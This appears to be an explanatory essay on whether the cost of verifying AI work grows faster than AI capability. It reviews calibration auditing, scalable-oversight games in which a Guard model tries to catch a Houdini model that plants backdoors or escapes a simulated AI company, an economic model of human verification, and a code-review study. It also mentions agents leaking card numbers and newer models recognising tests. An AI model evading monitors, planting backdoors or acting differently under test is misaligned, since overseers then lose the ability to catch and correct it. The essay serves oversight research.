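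This reduces the number of labels needed for estimation to about *e*/δ², or 1/*e* when δ equals *e*. For an error rate of 0.001, that is about 1,000 labels instead of a million. If capability means 1/*e*, the number of labels now grows as fast as capability. Only the auditor's method has changed, not the model or the claim.

Wang tried active querying with three language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The estimates of miscalibration from 2,000 labelled questions were off by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. According to Wang, no current evaluation framework supports this method on a large scale.

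Wang proves that any method of estimating a model's calibration without labels can be wrong by 50 percentage points or more in the worst case, because a calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one could give the same answers with the same confidence. This includes asking a second AI model to judge the first, but the worst case leaves out any information the judge has about the subject. A judge that can solve the problems can supply labels, although some will be wrong.

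Wang also claims that verification cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in an AI system's work. If each step multiplies *L* by 2, the verification cost of a ten-step system is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times that of a system with a constant of 1. Agents that work on long tasks would then be much harder to check. But this multiplication gives only an upper bound on *L* for the whole system, and the real value may be much smaller. In Wang's one test with real models, *L* was 3.05 for a chain of two models and 1.41 for one of them alone, which is too little evidence to tell whether the growth continues over longer chains.

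### Overseers and the models they oversee

In software companies, AI models already check some of the work that other models produce. Engels and colleagues studied how well this kind of oversight works as both models improve. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other side, the Houdini. Each model received two Elo ratings in each game, one for each role. By the usual Elo formula, the probability that the Guard wins is

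*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

where *E*_H is the Houdini's rating and *E*_G is the Guard's. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, *g*. For this they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They describe the relationship with three straight lines:

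- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂

A simple game shows why the line might be flat at both ends. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models below *g*₁ play too badly for small differences in ability to matter. Models above *g*₂ have found the winning strategy, which is to reach 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way to 21, so further ability doesn't raise their rating. Between these points, the rating rises by α for each point of general ability.

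The slopes differ in the four games that represent oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | Which role's rating rises more steeply | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault that somebody planted | Houdini | 10.0% |
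| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story about an AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

Results can also vary within one game. In Debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three sets of questions, but on a fourth the ratings for both roles were mostly flat.

The Houdini slope in Backdoor Code is steeper because stronger models were more likely to produce a program that worked as the game required. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no harder for the Guard to detect.

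Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal ratings, and both then gain 400 points of general ability. If the Guard's rating rises by half a point for each general point (a slope of 0.5) and the Houdini's rises by one point (a slope of 1), the Houdini ends up 200 points ahead, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, the Guard's chance rises to 76%.

This comparison avoids much of the trouble with scales of capability, because stretching the scale of general ability would change both slopes by the same factor and leave the steeper one steeper.

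### What the success rates mean

The 400-point gap is in general ability, so the win formula alone doesn't give the success rates in the table. Engels and colleagues calculated those rates from the fitted lines for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step.

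For example, suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. The trusted model has to oversee a model that is 800 points stronger in general ability. In a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead and the Guard has a 9% chance of succeeding. With four steps of 200 points each, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step, which gives it a 76% chance at each and a 33% chance of succeeding at all four. With eight steps of 100 points, its chance at each rises to 85%, but its chance at all eight is only 27%.

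Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, but the calculated success rates are still low. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap in ability grows.

The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue and that the steps are independent. Real mistakes might be connected, for example if one faulty overseer passes its fault to the next. The games are also simple, and the experiments measured only single steps of oversight.

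These figures don't measure verification cost directly. A falling success rate suggests that a Guard would need more time or computation to maintain it, but doesn't show how much more, or whether any amount would be enough. Researchers could measure the cost by fixing a success rate, such as 90%, and recording how much computation the Guard needs to reach it against increasingly strong opponents.

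### Human time as the limit

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which people have to verify the work that AI does. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the work can't fall in the same way, because it depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and competition encourages companies to use the unchecked work.

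This is closest to the reading of "faster than capability" on which checks cost more than people can afford.

In the model, AI labour is useful only if people verify it. If *A* is the amount of AI labour and *s* is the share that people can verify, the useful amount is *s* × *A*. Suppose the payment company's engineer can spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews and each review takes 15 minutes, so she can review 6,000 repairs a year. If the agent makes 6,000 repairs a year, *s* is 100%. If it makes 60,000, *s* falls to 10% and the company still has only 6,000 reviewed repairs.

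This works for output claims when someone has to read every output. It works less well for claims about rates, because the size of a random sample doesn't have to grow with the number of repairs. As with test jobs, 3,000 random repairs without a serious fault would put the upper limit on the rate of serious faults at about 0.1%, whether the agent made 60,000 repairs or six million. She still won't know which of the unsampled repairs are faulty. The sample may be enough for a company that can correct mistakes later.

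The limit on verification also comes partly from how verification is defined. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as "execution" once it becomes measurable, as with a test that a program either passes or fails. Verification then includes only the checks that still require human judgement, so it necessarily depends on human time. If Lean's kernel replaces a month of checking by mathematicians, that checking becomes execution under their definition, whereas most people would say that verification now required less work.

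Even the remaining checks don't have a fixed cost. In the model, people's capacity to check is the time they spend multiplied by their experience, so an expert can verify more in an hour than a beginner. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will take over the junior work through which people become experts. That worry seems reasonable, but companies could train people in other ways, such as the simulated practice that Catalini and colleagues recommend. They also expect better tools to increase what each person can check. How quickly the cost changes therefore depends on what companies and governments do.

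Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can do the remaining checking, because models that share blind spots would give people false confidence. This is a serious problem when models make the same mistakes, but it doesn't mean that AI checking adds nothing. Judges in the Debate experiments oversaw better as their general ability rose. Researchers have to measure how much human checking AI can replace for each task.

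The paper also uses "verify" very broadly, to include validating outcomes, auditing behaviour, and establishing whether an agent's work matches what people intended. A single verification cost for all of these can hide large differences. The payment company might be able to test a repair in five minutes but have no affordable way to establish that the agent would never leak card numbers. Better testing tools could make the repair easier to test without making it any easier to rule out a leak.

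### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized software company where AI greatly increased the amount of work that needed checking. The study covers January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

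The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to control for other changes. Their main estimate is that AI use increased a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

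More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by only 1.5, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company changed how it reviewed them:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
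| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

People still did more reviewing than before. While the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a human review grew by a factor of about 2.4, and the number with a written human comment by about 1.7. The typical reviewer continued to comment on only about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment as before. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading or a quick glance, so these figures aren't an exact measure of reviewers' effort.

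He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures include only faults that somebody noticed and corrected. With fewer people reading the code, some faults could go unnoticed for longer.

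The study measures the number of pull requests per reviewer but has no record of the hours reviewers spent. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They might have taken more work to review, but they might also have spent more time waiting or been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

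It also doesn't show whether more capable models make code harder to check. Three new models came out during the study, but developers were also using AI more heavily. When He and colleagues tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Reviewers may have had twice as much to do simply because there was more code, even if each change was as easy to check as before.

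The company's experience gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' expectation that human checking will fall behind AI output. Their assumption about the cost of automation is harder to test here. The company's spending per pull request on one AI coding tool rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, but developers were also giving AI much more of the work, so the cost of automating any particular task could still have fallen.

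These results come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limits on its use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard them as an upper bound on what most companies should expect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure on reviewers in other organisations. Developers reported that more and larger pull requests, along with poor quality, could lead to fatigue and skipped reviews. The company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

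### The four results together

| Work | Claim verified | Unit of cost | Measure of capability | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | The model's confidence matches its accuracy | Labelled answers | Error rate, *e* | About 1/*e* labels to detect miscalibration of size *e*, and up to 1/*e*² to estimate it with random labelling. Active querying reduces this to about 1/*e*. |
| Engels and colleagues | A Guard can judge, catch or stop a Houdini | None (the study measures success) | Elo rating on Chatbot Arena | Calculated success of 9.4% to 51.7% at a 400-point gap. The slopes differ between games. |
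| Catalini and colleagues | Outcomes, behaviour and intent together | Human time | None (the model uses the cost of automating tasks) | In theory, AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to verify. |
| He and colleagues | Changes to a program are acceptable | Pull requests per reviewer | None (the study counts pull requests) | The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. |

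Only Wang's result gives a growth rate for verification cost that readers can compare with a growth rate for capability. The consultant could use it to support "faster than capability" by measuring capability as accuracy. A rival consultant could use the detection result and measure capability as 1/*e* to show that verification cost and capability grow at the same rate.

### Whether any of this applies to alignment

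None of the four works measures the cost of verifying that a system is aligned. A payment agent could be perfectly calibrated about its repairs and still steal card numbers. Some of Wang's reasoning also applies to misconduct, because an auditor needs more trials to establish a lower rate of misuse. But if the company keeps the same limit on misuse for a more capable agent, this reasoning does not imply that the auditor needs more trials.

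The experiments by Engels and colleagues are the most relevant, because the Guard faces a model that is trying to defeat it. The researchers told the model to do this, so the results are evidence about how well a Guard would deal with misconduct, but not about how often a model would choose to misbehave. A reliable monitor would still help the payment company by making it less dependent on the agent's disposition.

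Catalini and colleagues include intent in what people have to verify, but they don't give a separate cost for it. Code review, which He and colleagues studied, can reveal some harmful changes, such as a new routine that sends card numbers to an outside address, but it can't show what an agent did outside those changes.

Researchers could measure the resources needed to verify at least one disposition by testing a fixed claim on several generations of models. The claim might be that an agent tries to send out card numbers on fewer than one job in 1,000. For each generation, they could record the hours, money and computation needed to confirm or reject the claim at 95% confidence. The number of test jobs might stay the same while each job became harder to design, because newer models were better at recognising tests.
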